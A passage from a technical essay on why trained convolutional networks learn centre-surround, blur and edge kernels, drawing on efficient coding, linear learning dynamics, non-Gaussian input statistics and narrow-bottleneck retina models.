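A linear filter can give positive or negative outputs, but a nerve cell can't fire at a negative rate. Suppose contrast varies evenly between −1 and 1. A single cell that signals both positive and negative contrast could fire at a rate of 1 for zero contrast and go up or down from there, so its average rate would be 1. Two rectified cells, one responding only to positive contrast and the other only to negative, fire at a combined average rate of 0.5. Rectification together with a limit on average firing therefore favours separate on and off cells.

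Karklin and Simoncelli's model learned separate populations of on-centre and off-centre filters without having this division built in. Each population covered the whole image. The off-centre filters were smaller and more numerous, as in the primate retina.

Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues, in *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding* (2018), extended the account to natural movies. Their model cells have to preserve enough information for a linear decoder to reconstruct the movie. The quantity to maximise is

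$$V-\lambda\sum_j\langle Y_j^2\rangle^{p/2},$$

where $V$ is the share of the input's variance that the decoder recovers, $Y_j$ is the output of cell $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of firing. For still images, one type of cell and $p=2$, the best filter has squared gain

$$F^2=\frac1Q\Bigl(\frac{1}{\sqrt\lambda}-\frac1Q\Bigr),$$

or zero where this is negative. $Q^2$ is the ratio of image power to output noise. Since $1/Q$ is proportional to $f$, the squared gain rises with frequency and then falls back to zero, which is again band-pass. But at low frequencies the gain itself rises only as $\sqrt f$, so the output's power still falls as $1/f$. A limited firing budget thus leads to partial whitening under this objective.

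Ocko and colleagues also show how the price of firing can remove the freedom to rotate. Rotating the filters doesn't affect the reconstruction, because the output noise is the same in all directions, and it leaves the total variance of the signals unchanged. With $p=1$, however, the cost is the sum of standard deviations. Two cells with variances of 1 and 1 cost 2, while two with variances of 1.6 and 0.4 cost about 1.90. Unequal, specialised cells are therefore cheaper. (Fully whitened signals would offer no such saving, since they have the same variance after any rotation.)

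In the best solution for movies with two cell types, one type had large, fast receptive fields and the other had small, slow ones, like the parasol and midget cells of the primate retina. At a reconstruction error of 0.5%, the two types together needed 33% less firing than a single type.

Ocko and colleagues had to add rectification to get on and off cells. They trained a network to reconstruct movies, with ReLU outputs, a limit on total firing and a penalty on large weights. The four cell types became on and off versions of the two earlier ones, with visible centres and surrounds. They set the paired populations to equal sizes, so the simulation doesn't explain equal numbers of on and off cells, though they also found that equal sizes are locally optimal for contrast that is symmetric about zero. The theory doesn't extend easily to other animals, and they found no good match in the mouse.

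Classifiers are not normally trained to limit how active their units are, but rectification alone can make pairs of opposite filters useful, as in InceptionV1's first layer, because it discards each filter's negative responses. In ConvNeXt V2, no rectification directly follows the depthwise convolution, so the sign of each kernel is arbitrary. This explains the even split between on-centre and off-centre kernels better than efficient coding does.

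### From the retina to trained classifiers

A classifier's loss rewards correct labels and does not directly reward whitened or sparse outputs. Natural images alone don't determine the filters either. In classifiers that Lindsey and colleagues trained on small photographs, most second-layer units had oriented receptive fields, and centre-surround fields appeared in that layer only when they reduced it to a few channels.

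The master key filters make a rough check possible. Suppose a depthwise layer received maps with the spectrum of a photograph. A 7-pixel kernel can hold gratings from one cycle per 7 positions to one cycle per 2, and exact whitening needs 3.5 times as much gain at the fine end as at the coarse end. These are the gains for vertical stripes, calculated from two of Lindeberg and colleagues' idealised filters and two textbook operators:

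| Kernel | Gain at one cycle per 7 positions | Gain at one cycle per 2 positions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact whitening | – | – | 3.50 |
| Five-point Laplacian, sign reversed | 0.75 | 4.00 | 5.31 |
| Difference of two neighbours | 0.87 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Sharpening filter | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.42 |
| Plain Gaussian | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The Laplacian, whose surround fully balances its centre, overshoots whitening, while the sharpening filter whitens only slightly. The plain Gaussian, the closest match for most kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, makes the spectrum steeper. Even if those kernels had an unreported flat surround that fully balanced the centre and so cancelled uniform brightness, the ratio would rise only from 0.55 to 0.71. Most of this network's kernels therefore probably work against whitening on maps that resemble photographs, except perhaps at the very lowest frequencies.

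Without an independent estimate of the noise in a feature map, the mixture of blurs and surrounds can't count as evidence for efficient coding. The theory could explain the blurs as averaging that might suppress noise, meaning variation irrelevant to the label, but without that estimate it could explain any mixture. Trockman and colleagues' frozen random kernels are also a problem for the theory, because they nearly matched ordinarily trained kernels in ConvNeXt Tiny without any built-in preference for a surround.

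Feature maps may also have different spectra from photographs. A horizontal derivative multiplies power by $f_x^2$, so a $1/f^2$ image becomes a map with power $f_x^2/(f_x^2+f_y^2)$. This power depends on orientation but not on spatial frequency, so the spectrum is already flat along any one direction, with nothing left to whiten. A blurred and downsampled photograph keeps roughly its original spectrum because natural images are approximately scale-invariant. If late feature maps were mostly like such copies, image statistics could help explain why similar kernels recur at every depth, whereas efficient coding would predict different kernels in different layers if the maps were more like derivatives. Nonlinearities and residual connections make it hard to determine mathematically which description fits better.

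Efficient coding is therefore an unproven explanation for the depthwise kernels. One could test it by measuring the spectrum of the maps entering each depthwise layer and comparing the gain needed to whiten them with that of the trained kernels. A more direct experiment would repeat the marmoset comparison with networks, training one on ordinary photographs and another on whitened ones. If the surrounds come from the spectrum of the images, they should weaken or disappear in the network trained on whitened photographs.

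## How the shapes form during training

If the filters get their shapes from the training photographs, they must do so through the steps of gradient descent, so the order in which the shapes appear is a clue to their origin.

### The first fifty epochs of a ConvMixer

Babaiee and colleagues followed a ConvMixer with 768 channels and 32 layers from its random initialization to epoch 50, a sixth of the way through its normal training. At several points they matched its kernels to the strip of known shapes. At epoch 5, no layer had more than about 15% of its kernels near a known shape. The highest share in any layer rose to around 40% by epoch 10 and around 70% by epoch 50. On-centre kernels appeared first.

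This order may not show which shapes began to form first, because a kernel gets a label only when the shape accounts for about half of its variance. A shape can grow for a long time under the starting noise before the method detects it, so the first label to appear may belong to the shape that grows largest, even if others began to grow just as early. The on-centre label also includes plain blurs, and the group gives no weight sums for these epochs, so the earliest on-centre kernels may have no surround.

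A kernel's sign can matter in ConvMixer because a nonlinear step follows the depthwise convolution, and this could make on-centre kernels form earlier than off-centre ones. If the sign were arbitrary, both types should appear at the same time.

### Two runs without clear shapes

The same group trained this ConvMixer on two small datasets. The first was ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, on which they trained for 200 epochs. They wanted this network to overfit, so they left out regularisation, the measures that discourage a network from memorising its training images. The second was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The printed sample kernels from both networks have no clear patterns. Babaiee and colleagues see this as a hint that the shapes develop when a network learns to generalise rather than memorise.

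A simpler explanation for the ten-class result is that the network took too few training steps, which is probable unless the group used much smaller batches. Ten ImageNet classes contain about 13,000 photographs, so in 200 epochs the network processed 2.6 million images, the equivalent of two epochs on the full set. After five epochs on the full set, the same architecture also had very few recognisable kernels. Overfitting would have made this worse, because once a network has memorised its images, the loss approaches zero and later steps hardly change the weights.

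The CIFAR-10 result may be due to the size of the images, which are only 32 pixels wide. In another experiment with this architecture, Babaiee and colleagues used 14-pixel patches, which would turn such an image into a map of 2×2 positions. On a map that small, only the middle 3×3 weights of a 7×7 kernel ever overlap the image. The other 40 always multiply padding, so they receive no gradient and keep their random initial values. Babaiee and colleagues don't give the patch size for the CIFAR-10 run or say whether they enlarged the images, so they may have avoided this problem.

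Trockman and colleagues also trained ConvMixers on CIFAR-10, but with patches 1 or 2 pixels wide, which leave maps of 32×32 or 16×16 positions. In these networks, which had 256 channels and 8 layers, the larger kernels developed structure. Their covariances resembled those of ConvMixers trained on ImageNet, though the ImageNet networks had finer structure in late layers, including a checkerboard pattern. The covariances show that kernels can become smooth and concentrated in the middle without training on a large collection of photographs, but not how many kernels would match a spot or an edge.

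The evidence for a link with generalisation is weak. The ten-class run changed the number of images, the number of classes, the regularisation and the number of steps at once. Both runs used a single architecture, and the group judged the kernels by eye instead of reporting the share in each cluster. A better test would be to train networks on ten classes for as many steps as on full ImageNet, with and without regularisation, and sort the kernels with the autoencoder.

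### Weight decay and leftover noise

One common form of regularisation, weight decay, directly affects how clean a kernel looks. At each step it shrinks every weight slightly:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(\text{gradient step})-\eta\lambda w,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. If the images provide no consistent gradient for some part of a kernel's random starting pattern, that part shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step. Without weight decay, it stays.

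In Trockman and colleagues' longest CIFAR-10 runs, the weight decay $\lambda$ was 0.01 and the learning rate peaked at 0.01. The runs lasted 200 epochs, or about 19,600 steps with batches of 512. If the learning rate averages half its peak, weight decay shrinks the starting noise to $e^{-0.98}$, or 38%, of its original size, and its variance to 14%. The published recipe for ConvNeXt-Tiny uses a peak learning rate of 0.004, a weight decay of 0.05 and about 94,000 steps. By the same calculation, less than a thousandth of the starting noise remains. This may be one reason ConvNeXt's kernels are so clean.

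This calculation ignores the noise that training adds. Both recipes use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. AdamW therefore still changes a weight by steps of ordinary size when its gradient is tiny and random, which can roughen a kernel again. None of the training runs described here varied only the weight decay or only the optimiser, so they don't show how strongly either affects kernel smoothness.

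### Strong correlations before weak ones

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the course of training exactly for some simple linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers. With two layers, the output is $y=W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, but two layers learn differently from one.

The correlations between inputs and desired outputs split into independent modes. Each mode links one input pattern to one output pattern and has a strength $s$. Let $a$ be the weight that the first layer gives to a mode's input pattern, and $b$ the weight from there to its output pattern. For whitened inputs and suitable starting weights, gradient descent gives

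$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so two tiny weights hardly change at first. As they grow, they speed each other up until their product $u=ab$ approaches $s$ and the growth stops. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, the solution is

$$u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0}.$$

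Take two modes with strengths 1 and 0.5, both starting at $u_0=0.001$. As a percentage of their final values, they grow as follows:

| Time, in units of $\tau$ | Strong mode ($s=1$) | Weak mode ($s=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3.45 | 50 | 6 |
| 6.21 | 99.6 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 98 |

The network almost finishes learning the strong mode before it has learned half of the weak one. In a single layer, each mode would instead follow $\tau\,du/dt=s-u$, so starting from zero, both would be half learned at the same time, after $0.69\tau$.

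In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights followed these curves closely. A network with a nonlinear step did too, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) still uses this theory as its starting point, and cites later work showing that depth biases linear networks towards low-rank solutions, which use only a few modes.

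A depthwise kernel followed by a pointwise step also multiplies two learned factors, since channel $c$ contributes $W_{oc}K_c$ to output $o$. But each channel has only one kernel, which makes it like a linear network with a single hidden unit. Saxe and colleagues show that when a network has fewer hidden units than modes, the only stable outcome is to keep only the strongest modes. By this reasoning, each kernel should learn the strongest pattern for its channel, and the network can learn weaker patterns only in other channels.

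If several channels carry the same map, the linear theory predicts which patterns their kernels cover together, but not how each kernel mixes them. One kernel could be half spot and half edge, and another the complementary mixture. The theory therefore doesn't explain why so many individual kernels are clean examples of one shape.

### The leading patterns of a smooth patch

Photographs aren't whitened, so their patterns have unequal variances. Suppose an input pattern has variance $c$, and the best weight for it in the finished network is $\beta$. Then $s=c\beta$, and if the patterns still evolve independently, the equation for $u$ becomes

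$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2c\,u\,(\beta-u).$$

Among equally useful patterns, the network learns those with the largest variance first. For a smooth signal, we can work out which these are. Take three pixels in a row, each with variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and 0.81 between the two ends:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.81\\0.9&1&0.9\\0.81&0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The uncorrelated patterns are the eigenvectors of $C$, the vectors that the matrix only stretches, and each stretching factor is the variance of its pattern. The matrix doesn't change if we reverse the row of pixels, so each pattern must be either symmetric or antisymmetric. With three pixels, the only antisymmetric pattern is $(-1,0,1)$. Multiplying it by $C$ gives $(-0.19,0,0.19)$, so its variance is 0.19. The two symmetric patterns have the form $(1,q,1)$, which leads to a quadratic equation for $q$. The results,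 scaled to unit length, are:

| Pattern | Weights | Variance | Share of total variance | Time until half learned, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.57, 0.59, 0.57 | 2.74 | 91% | 1 |
| First difference | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0.19 | 6% | 14 |
| Second difference | −0.42, 0.81, −0.42 | 0.07 | 2% | 40 |

The order is the same for other smooth signals. Near any point, a smooth signal is roughly a constant plus a slope plus a curvature, and over a short patch each term varies less than the one before.

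In two dimensions, if the covariance is the product of a horizontal and a vertical covariance, the patterns are products of those in the table. A blob has the largest variance (7.51), followed by the horizontal and vertical first derivatives (0.52 each), the two unmixed second derivatives (0.19 each) and a mixed second derivative (0.04). Neither the blob nor the first derivatives have a centre with an opposing surround. An equal mixture of the two unmixed second derivatives does, although on a 3×3 grid the opposing weights are only in the corners.

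If depthwise kernels follow this order, blurs should appear first, then edges, then real surrounds. The first on-centre kernels in the ConvMixer would then be mostly blurs that look centre-surround after mean-centring. This conjecture assumes a linear network and patterns equally useful for the task. It also ignores AdamW, which probably shortens the delay before each pattern appears by enlarging the steps when gradients become small. One test is to calculate $\rho$, the ratio of opposing weight to centre-sign weight, for kernels saved at epochs 5 and 10. Values near zero for most on-centre kernels would support the conjecture.

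The derivation also fails to predict two properties of trained kernels. Because the two first derivatives have equal variance, any mixture of them is equally good, so diagonal edges should be as common as horizontal and vertical ones, but the printed samples contain few. The predicted blob is much too wide. For a row of seven pixels with the same correlations, the end weights of the leading pattern are 88% as large as the middle one, whereas the fitted blurs in ConvNeXt V2 fall almost to zero two pixels from the centre.

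### Linear networks learn waves

Larger kernels make the discrepancy worse. *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis, 2023) extended the linear theory to a convolutional network with one kernel as large as the image. This network also learns strong modes before weak ones, in sudden transitions, but its kernel ends up as a sum of a few gratings that span the whole image.

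This happens because the gratings within a mode compete. Let $P_j$ be the power of grating $j$ in the kernel and $q_j$ its amplitude in the mode's input pattern. If the modes share no gratings, then approximately

$$\frac{dP_j}{dt}\propto P_j\,q_j\,(s-\hat s),$$

where $\hat s$ is the strength of the mode that the network has learned so far. The last factor is the same for all gratings in the mode, and it falls to zero once the mode is learned. Suppose two gratings start with a power of one millionth, and their amplitudes are 1 and 0.7. By the time the first has grown a millionfold, to a power of 1, the second has grown by a factor of $10^{6\times0.7}$, or about 16,000, and has a power of only 0.016. A modest difference in the images becomes a large one in the kernel. The gratings that win are those most prominent in the mode, which need not be the broad ones.

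Pinson and colleagues also trained two networks on CIFAR-10, each with four convolutional layers and 8×8 kernels. One was linear, and the other had ReLU steps and pooling. Both learned the modes in order and eventually learned them equally well, but the nonlinear network reached a lower loss. The modes depend only on averages and correlations, so the nonlinear network must also have used other properties of the images.

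### Sharp edges make filters local

Such properties can also make filters local. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, showed this with artificial images. They started with smooth Gaussian noise $z$, in which the correlation between two pixels depends only on their distance, and computed each pixel as

$$x_i=\frac{\psi(gz_i)}{Z(g)}.$$

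Here $\psi$ is an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, and $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. When the gain $g$ is small, the curve is nearly straight and the images remain Gaussian. A large gain pushes most pixels towards one of two values, so the images consist of light and dark regions with sharp edges.

The network had to distinguish images with a short correlation length from images with a long one. It had 100 hidden units, each connected to every pixel, so nothing in its design favoured local filters. It classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half of its units developed a small patch of strong weights, with weights near zero elsewhere, and the others learned rapidly oscillating waves across the whole image.

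For comparison, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the network on Gaussian images with the same covariances. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no unit became local, and all the weights became combinations of waves, as in the linear theory. Correlations between pairs of pixels are therefore not enough to produce local filters in this network.

Early in training, networks trained on Gaussian images had the same test error as networks trained on non-Gaussian images with the same pairwise correlations, so only those correlations mattered at that stage. The errors diverged later, just as the weights began to concentrate. Ingrosso and Goldt traced the change to the fourth-order cumulant, which measures correlations among four pixels beyond those that pairwise correlations imply, and which is zero for Gaussian images. They split the equation for a single unit's weights into a pairwise part and a part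 that depends on this cumulant. With only the pairwise part, the weights stayed spread out.

They also trained a convolutional network on a one-dimensional version of the task. Its filters resembled these local patches and stayed much the same for kernel widths from 9 to 59, which fits the small central shapes in RepLKNet's 27×27 kernels. They found that the local structure of the cumulant becomes visible only with enough samples. A shortage of images could therefore have contributed to the noisy kernels in the ten-class run, along with the shortage of steps.

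### When a single unit becomes local

Non-Gaussian inputs don't always lead to local filters. To find out which do, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derived an equation for the early training of one ReLU unit on a similar task:

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt}=\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1w}{\sqrt{w^T\Sigma_1w}}\right)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w.$$

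$\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariances of the two classes. For pixels with variance 1, the expression in the large brackets is the correlation $a$ between the pixel at each position and the unit's total input. The function $\varphi$ acts on each position separately, and its form depends on how a single pixel's values are distributed. The last term depends only on covariances and mainly limits the size of the weights.

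For Gaussian pixels, the definition of $\varphi$ reduces to a straight line, $\varphi(a)=\sqrt{2/\pi}\,a$, which gives no position more than its proportional share. For pixels that are always 1 or −1, it becomes

$$\varphi(a)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{2(1-a^2)}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve. Compare a position where the correlation is 0.2 with one where it is 0.8. The Gaussian line gives 0.16 and 0.64, a ratio of four. The curve for two-valued pixels gives 0.16 and 0.82, a ratio of five. The stronger position gains on the weaker one, and as training repeats this, the weights gather in one place.

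According to Lufkin and colleagues, a unit becomes local if the excess kurtosis of the pixel values is sufficiently negative and does not if it is sufficiently positive. For values with mean zero, excess kurtosis is $E[x^4]/E[x^2]^2-3$. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −2, the lowest possible, for two equally likely values. Positive excess kurtosis means most pixels are near average and a few are extreme. Simulations of a single unit from 30 random starts supported the finding for two families of distributions. For two-valued inputs, the equation predicted the exact position of the peak in 26 of 28 runs.

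They also proved that elliptical distributions, a broad class of inputs, lead to waves instead of local filters under mild conditions. This class includes the Gaussian and distributions with very heavy tails. Independent component analysis, by contrast, learned local filters from pixels with strongly positive kurtosis.

The theory doesn't transfer easily to depthwise kernels. Lufkin and colleagues didn't test it on photographs, and the maps inside a network may not have the statistics it requires. For example, the sparse outputs of edge filters have positive excess kurtosis. The theory would predict spread-out kernels for a layer that receives such maps, yet spots a few pixels wide occur at every depth. Normalisation and interactions between channels could change this prediction, but nobody has derived their effect for such a layer.

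The fields in this model also lack the orientation selectivity of edge filters. In the simulations, fields with separate subregions appeared when the inputs had first passed through a centre-surround filter. A surround in one layer might therefore help produce more complex filters in the next, but this does not explain how the first surround forms.

Neither model determines where a local patch forms. All positions are equivalent in the artificial images, and the patches of different units end up spread across the whole input. In depthwise kernels, however, the spots are nearly always in the exact centre, so something in the architecture probably favours that position.

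## How architecture selects the shapes

Lindsey and colleagues found that changing only the number of channels and layers in their networks turned oriented receptive fields into round ones. They kept the training photographs, loss and optimiser the same.

### A retina with few channels

In their network, two convolutional layers represent the retina, the first with 32 channels and the second with 1, 2, 4 or 32. Up to four more layers of 32 channels represent the visual cortex, and two fully connected layers then name the object. All kernels are 9×9 and move one pixel at a time, and a ReLU follows each convolution. The team trained ten networks of each design for 20 epochs on greyscale CIFAR-10.

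The narrow layer models the optic nerve, which has a limited number of fibres. Even at its narrowest, with one channel, the layer has 1,024 units for a 32×32 image, or one per pixel. The network therefore isn't forced to discard pixels, but this layer can apply only one filter at each position.

The team mapped each unit's receptive field by calculating how much the unit's activation changes when each pixel of a blank image changes slightly. Physiologists get the same map from a real cell by showing it faint random noise and averaging the patterns that make it fire. For a unit in the second layer, the map covers 17×17 pixels and combines the kernels of both retina layers.

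When the second layer had 32 channels, most of its receptive fields were oriented. When it had four, two or one, they were centre-surround, and oriented fields appeared in the next layer, which was the first cortex layer. An oriented unit there typically summed the outputs of centre-surround units lined up along its preferred edge, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for the brain. Changing the number of cortex layers made little difference, except that with no cortex layers the fields varied from run to run. First-layer fields had no clear structure, so the result applies to receptive fields rather than single kernels.

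The team also measured how round the fields are. They showed each unit bars at all angles and divided its strongest response at the best angle by its strongest response at right angles to it. The average was 1.56 for a one-channel retina and 3.05 for the next layer, compared with 1.97 for fields of random noise. A plain blur would score 1, so a low ratio is evidence of roundness but not of a surround. The evidence for a surround is the printed fields, which have regions of both signs, and the retina's output images, which look whitened.

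Several variations help narrow down the cause. With two narrow layers in a row, both had centre-surround fields, and oriented fields appeared only where the number of channels grew again. In another version, each position in the retina had its own kernels, so the number of units was limited but the number of kernel types was not. Centre-surround fields still appeared, in two distinct clusters, on-centre and off-centre. This retina was too large to train from scratch, so the team attached it to the later layers of a trained 32-channel network. Finally, the team trained the wide network with noisy images and a penalty on activity, to try to reproduce the centre-surround filters that Karklin and Simoncelli had found with efficient coding. The fields stayed oriented at every setting that still allowed the network to do its task.

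### What a deeper cortex changes

The more layers the cortex had, the more closely a narrow retina's output followed a linear function of the pixels. With one retina channel and four cortex layers, a linear model explained 90% of the output's variance. A linear decoder could also reconstruct the image better from a retina in front of a deeper cortex. Retinas in front of a shallow cortex kept less of the image, but a linear classifier could separate the object classes more easily from their output.

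Lindsey and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which the retina has to start the classification if few layers follow it, but can mainly pass on the image if many do. Single channels followed the same pattern. In ten networks with four retina channels each, the more linear channels separated the classes less well.

Even a nearly linear retina helped the next layer separate the classes, however. The team replaced one such retina with its best linear approximation, froze it and retrained the rest of the network. The first cortex layer then separated the classes much better than the first layer of a network without a bottleneck. They suspect that whitening is responsible. A surround makes the variances of different patterns more equal for the layers that follow. This would fit the linear theory of training, in which patterns with little variance take longest to learn.

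The trend doesn't extend to wide networks. With 32 retina channels, the output was most linear with one cortex layer and less linear with more layers, so we can't assume that early layers of a deep, wide network mainly pass on the image.

### A single first-layer filter

Bertoni, Citti and Sarti (2019), in *LGN-CNN*, made the first layer as narrow as possible by putting one 7×7 filter in front of an ordinary network, whose next layer had 64 filters. (LGN stands for lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between retina and cortex.) They trained the network on 5,000 greyscale photographs from STL-10, each in five random rotations. The filter had a correlation of 95.2% with a LoG of reversed sign, which has a positive centre and a negative surround. The correlation was 93.8% without them, so the rotations don't account for the filter's shape. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence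 of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, used a deeper network, an 11×11 filter and CIFAR-10, and found a correlation of 93.7%.

These correlations can't show that the filter has a surround, because computing a correlation subtracts the mean from both kernels, as the clustering did. On a 7×7 grid, a Gaussian blur with $\sigma=1$, which has no surround, still has a correlation of 0.99 with a sign-reversed LoG of width 1.5.

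A test with an optical illusion provides better evidence. Bertoni and colleagues took an image of two equally grey dots on a background that fades from white to black, filtered it with the learned kernel, and reconstructed it with an approximate inverse of that kernel. On a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), both dots were 0 in the original, but they were near −0.9 and 0.9 in the reconstruction. A blur would have let the gradual fade through, and the reconstruction would have restored the equal dots. The learned filter must therefore nearly cancel slow changes in brightness, which a symmetric filter can do only with a real surround.

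The published filter comes from a network whose weight decay was chosen, from six strengths, to give the roundest filter. The other runs, including those with a deeper network, also gave fairly round filters. The correlation between each of these filters and a rotationally averaged copy of itself ranged from 85% to 96%, compared with 97% for the published one.

When the first layer had two filters instead of one, the network learned an on-centre and an off-centre filter. Bertoni and colleagues point out that one might have expected oriented filters, since the photographs contain many contours.

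### Why a narrow layer favours round fields

A Gaussian first derivative at angle $\theta$ and a LoG respond to a grating of frequency $f$, whose brightness varies along direction $\varphi$, with gains proportional to

$$f\,|\cos(\varphi-\theta)|\,e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad f^2\,e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}.$$

An edge filter has zero gain for gratings that vary at right angles to the direction of its derivative. If it is the only filter, it removes those gratings from the image, and no later layer can recover them. The LoG responds equally to all orientations, so a single channel that has to serve every orientation should have a round filter of this kind.

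This explains why the filters are round but not why they have a surround, since a blur is also round. The argument also weakens quickly as channels are added. Two edge filters at right angles cover all directions, because $\cos^2+\sin^2=1$. A ReLU removes half of each filter's output, so full coverage may take four edge filters, one for each direction and sign, whereas two round filters are enough, one on-centre and one off-centre. Lindsey and colleagues also found round fields with four channels, where coverage gives no clear reason to prefer them.

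Bertoni and colleagues offer a more abstract argument. If rotating the filter doesn't change the loss, and only one filter minimises it, then that filter must be identical to all its rotations. A strictly convex loss has at most one minimum, but the loss of a real network is not convex. For example, an edge filter and its 180° rotation can do equally well if the later layers turn with it, but their average is a filter of zeros, which blocks the image. The team worked out the argument only for a network of one filter and a ReLU. When they trained this network, the filter came out close to a Gaussian, so here too symmetry alone didn't produce a surround.

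A more recent experiment suggests that the narrow layer may shape the fields by restricting the error signal. During ordinary training, this signal passes back through the narrow layer, so it has few dimensions by the time it reaches the retina. *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback* (2025) separates this effect from the layer's restriction of the image by delivering the error along its own path. Restricting the dimensions of the error signal produced centre-surround fields, whereas a narrow retina output with an unrestricted error signal produced oriented ones. If this holds generally, coverage can't be the main cause, because the narrow layer blocks just as much of the image however the error arrives. According to the same paper, animal retinas probably acquire their fields without such error signals.

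### Classifying units by their responses

Receptive-field maps like these are noisy and leave much to the eye. Harris and colleagues therefore rebuilt the network for colour images and classified its units by their responses, as physiologists do. They first recorded each unit's response to a black image as a baseline. Then they showed it greyscale gratings of many angles, frequencies and phases, and applied these rules:

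- A unit is spatially opponent if at least one grating raises its response above the baseline and at least one lowers it below.
- It is non-opponent if gratings change its response in only one direction.
- It is unresponsive if no grating changes it at all.

They tested for colour opponency using the same rules, but with uniform patches of every hue. A unit that is opponent in both tests is double opponent. They trained ten networks of each kind, with bottlenecks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 channels and cortex depths from zero to four. They trained 2,490 networks in total, including those for control experiments.

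The rule for gratings separates blurs from surrounds in a way that mean-centred shapes can't. Take a unit that applies one kernel directly to the pixels, and a grating whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the kernel's weights sum to $S$ and its gain for the grating is $A$, the response relative to black varies with the grating's phase between

$$\tfrac12(S-A)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12(S+A).$$

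The unit is opponent only if $A$ exceeds the absolute value of $S$ for some grating. In other words, the kernel must respond more strongly to some pattern of stripes than to uniform brightness. Applied to kernels from earlier sections, the rule gives:

| Kernel | Sum of weights $S$ | Largest gain $A$ for vertical stripes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 blur | 1 | below 1 | Non-opponent |
| Identity | 1 | 1 | Non-opponent |
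| 3×3 blur after mean-centring | 0 | 0.33 | Opponent |
| DoG, widths 1 and 2, on a 7×7 grid | 0.15 | 0.46 | Opponent |
| Sharpening filter | 1 | 1.89 | Opponent |
| Edge (−1, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 | Opponent |

Subtracting the mean from the blur kernel's weights changes its class. The inequality uses only the original weights, so anyone could apply it to the published depthwise kernels. Edge filters also satisfy it, so counting centre-surround kernels would require a second check that the response hardly depends on the grating's angle.

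The network's ReLU complicates the rule. If an edge detector has a slightly negative bias, its response to black is already zero and cannot go lower, so it counts as non-opponent under the rule even though its two halves oppose each other. With a narrow bottleneck, Lindsey and colleagues found oriented fields in the first cortex layer, while Harris and colleagues classified most units there as non-opponent. These findings appear to conflict, but the units could be edge detectors with a baseline of zero.

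In one printed example, a colour network with four bottleneck channels, the two methods disagree about one unit. Three units look like edge filters on their receptive-field maps, and all three are double opponent. The fourth looks like a red and blue centre-surround field, but no grating or hue lowers its response below the baseline. Harris and colleagues suggest that it may simply prefer blue. The network therefore has three edge filters and perhaps no real surround, although colour images also give its channels more information to encode than greyscale images do.

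Across the whole population, nearly all units in a one-channel bottleneck were colour opponent, and the vast majority in narrow bottlenecks were spatially opponent. With wide bottlenecks, the shares were about the same in every layer. These shares don't measure how many units were centre-surround, because edge detectors are also spatially opponent.

Randomly initialised networks had no opponent units, so training must create the opponency. Drawing the weights from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of trained filters produced some opponent units, but not the differences between layers. Randomly swapping the colour channels of the training images removed most colour opponency but left spatial opponency. Networks trained on street-view house numbers, where colour matters little, had less colour opponency even without this swapping. Cutting the images into squares and shuffling them reduced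 spatial opponency in the bottleneck only moderately.

The effect was weaker on larger images. On ImageNet photographs 128 pixels wide, the share of opponent units was high only for the tightest bottlenecks. These networks reached only 5–20% accuracy, so they are poor evidence either way. On landscape and street scenes of the same size, which the largest networks classified with up to 80% accuracy, opponent units were much more common. However, the layers after the bottleneck differed from each other only when the bottleneck had a single channel.

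A unit's type also depends partly on how much processing follows it, as well as on the width of its layer. Harris, Mihai and Hare's first paper on these networks, *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), found that each added cortex layer shifted the whole pattern one layer deeper. The later paper reports more opponent units in the second-to-last convolutional layer and fewer in the last.

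### Applying the argument to depthwise layers

All these experiments used ordinary convolutions. A depthwise layer has a different kind of bottleneck, since it may have hundreds of channels but only one kernel per channel.

We can work out which shape suits a channel best. Suppose many outputs need something from channel $c$, and output $o$ would ideally apply the kernel $D_o$ to it. The layer can only give it a multiple of the shared kernel, $W_{oc}K_c$. The $K_c$ with the smallest total squared error is the leading principal component of the $D_o$, calculated without subtracting their mean. If the outputs need line detectors at all angles, each of these is a mixture of three fixed shapes:

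$$g_{\theta\theta}=\tfrac12\nabla^2g+\tfrac12\cos2\theta\,(g_{xx}-g_{yy})+\sin2\theta\,g_{xy}.$$

Averaged over all angles, the LoG term accounts for two thirds of the squared weight, and the other two terms for a sixth each. The best shared kernel is therefore a LoG, which is centre-surround. An edge detector is a mixture of only two shapes, $g_\theta=\cos\theta\,g_x+\sin\theta\,g_y$, with equal shares:

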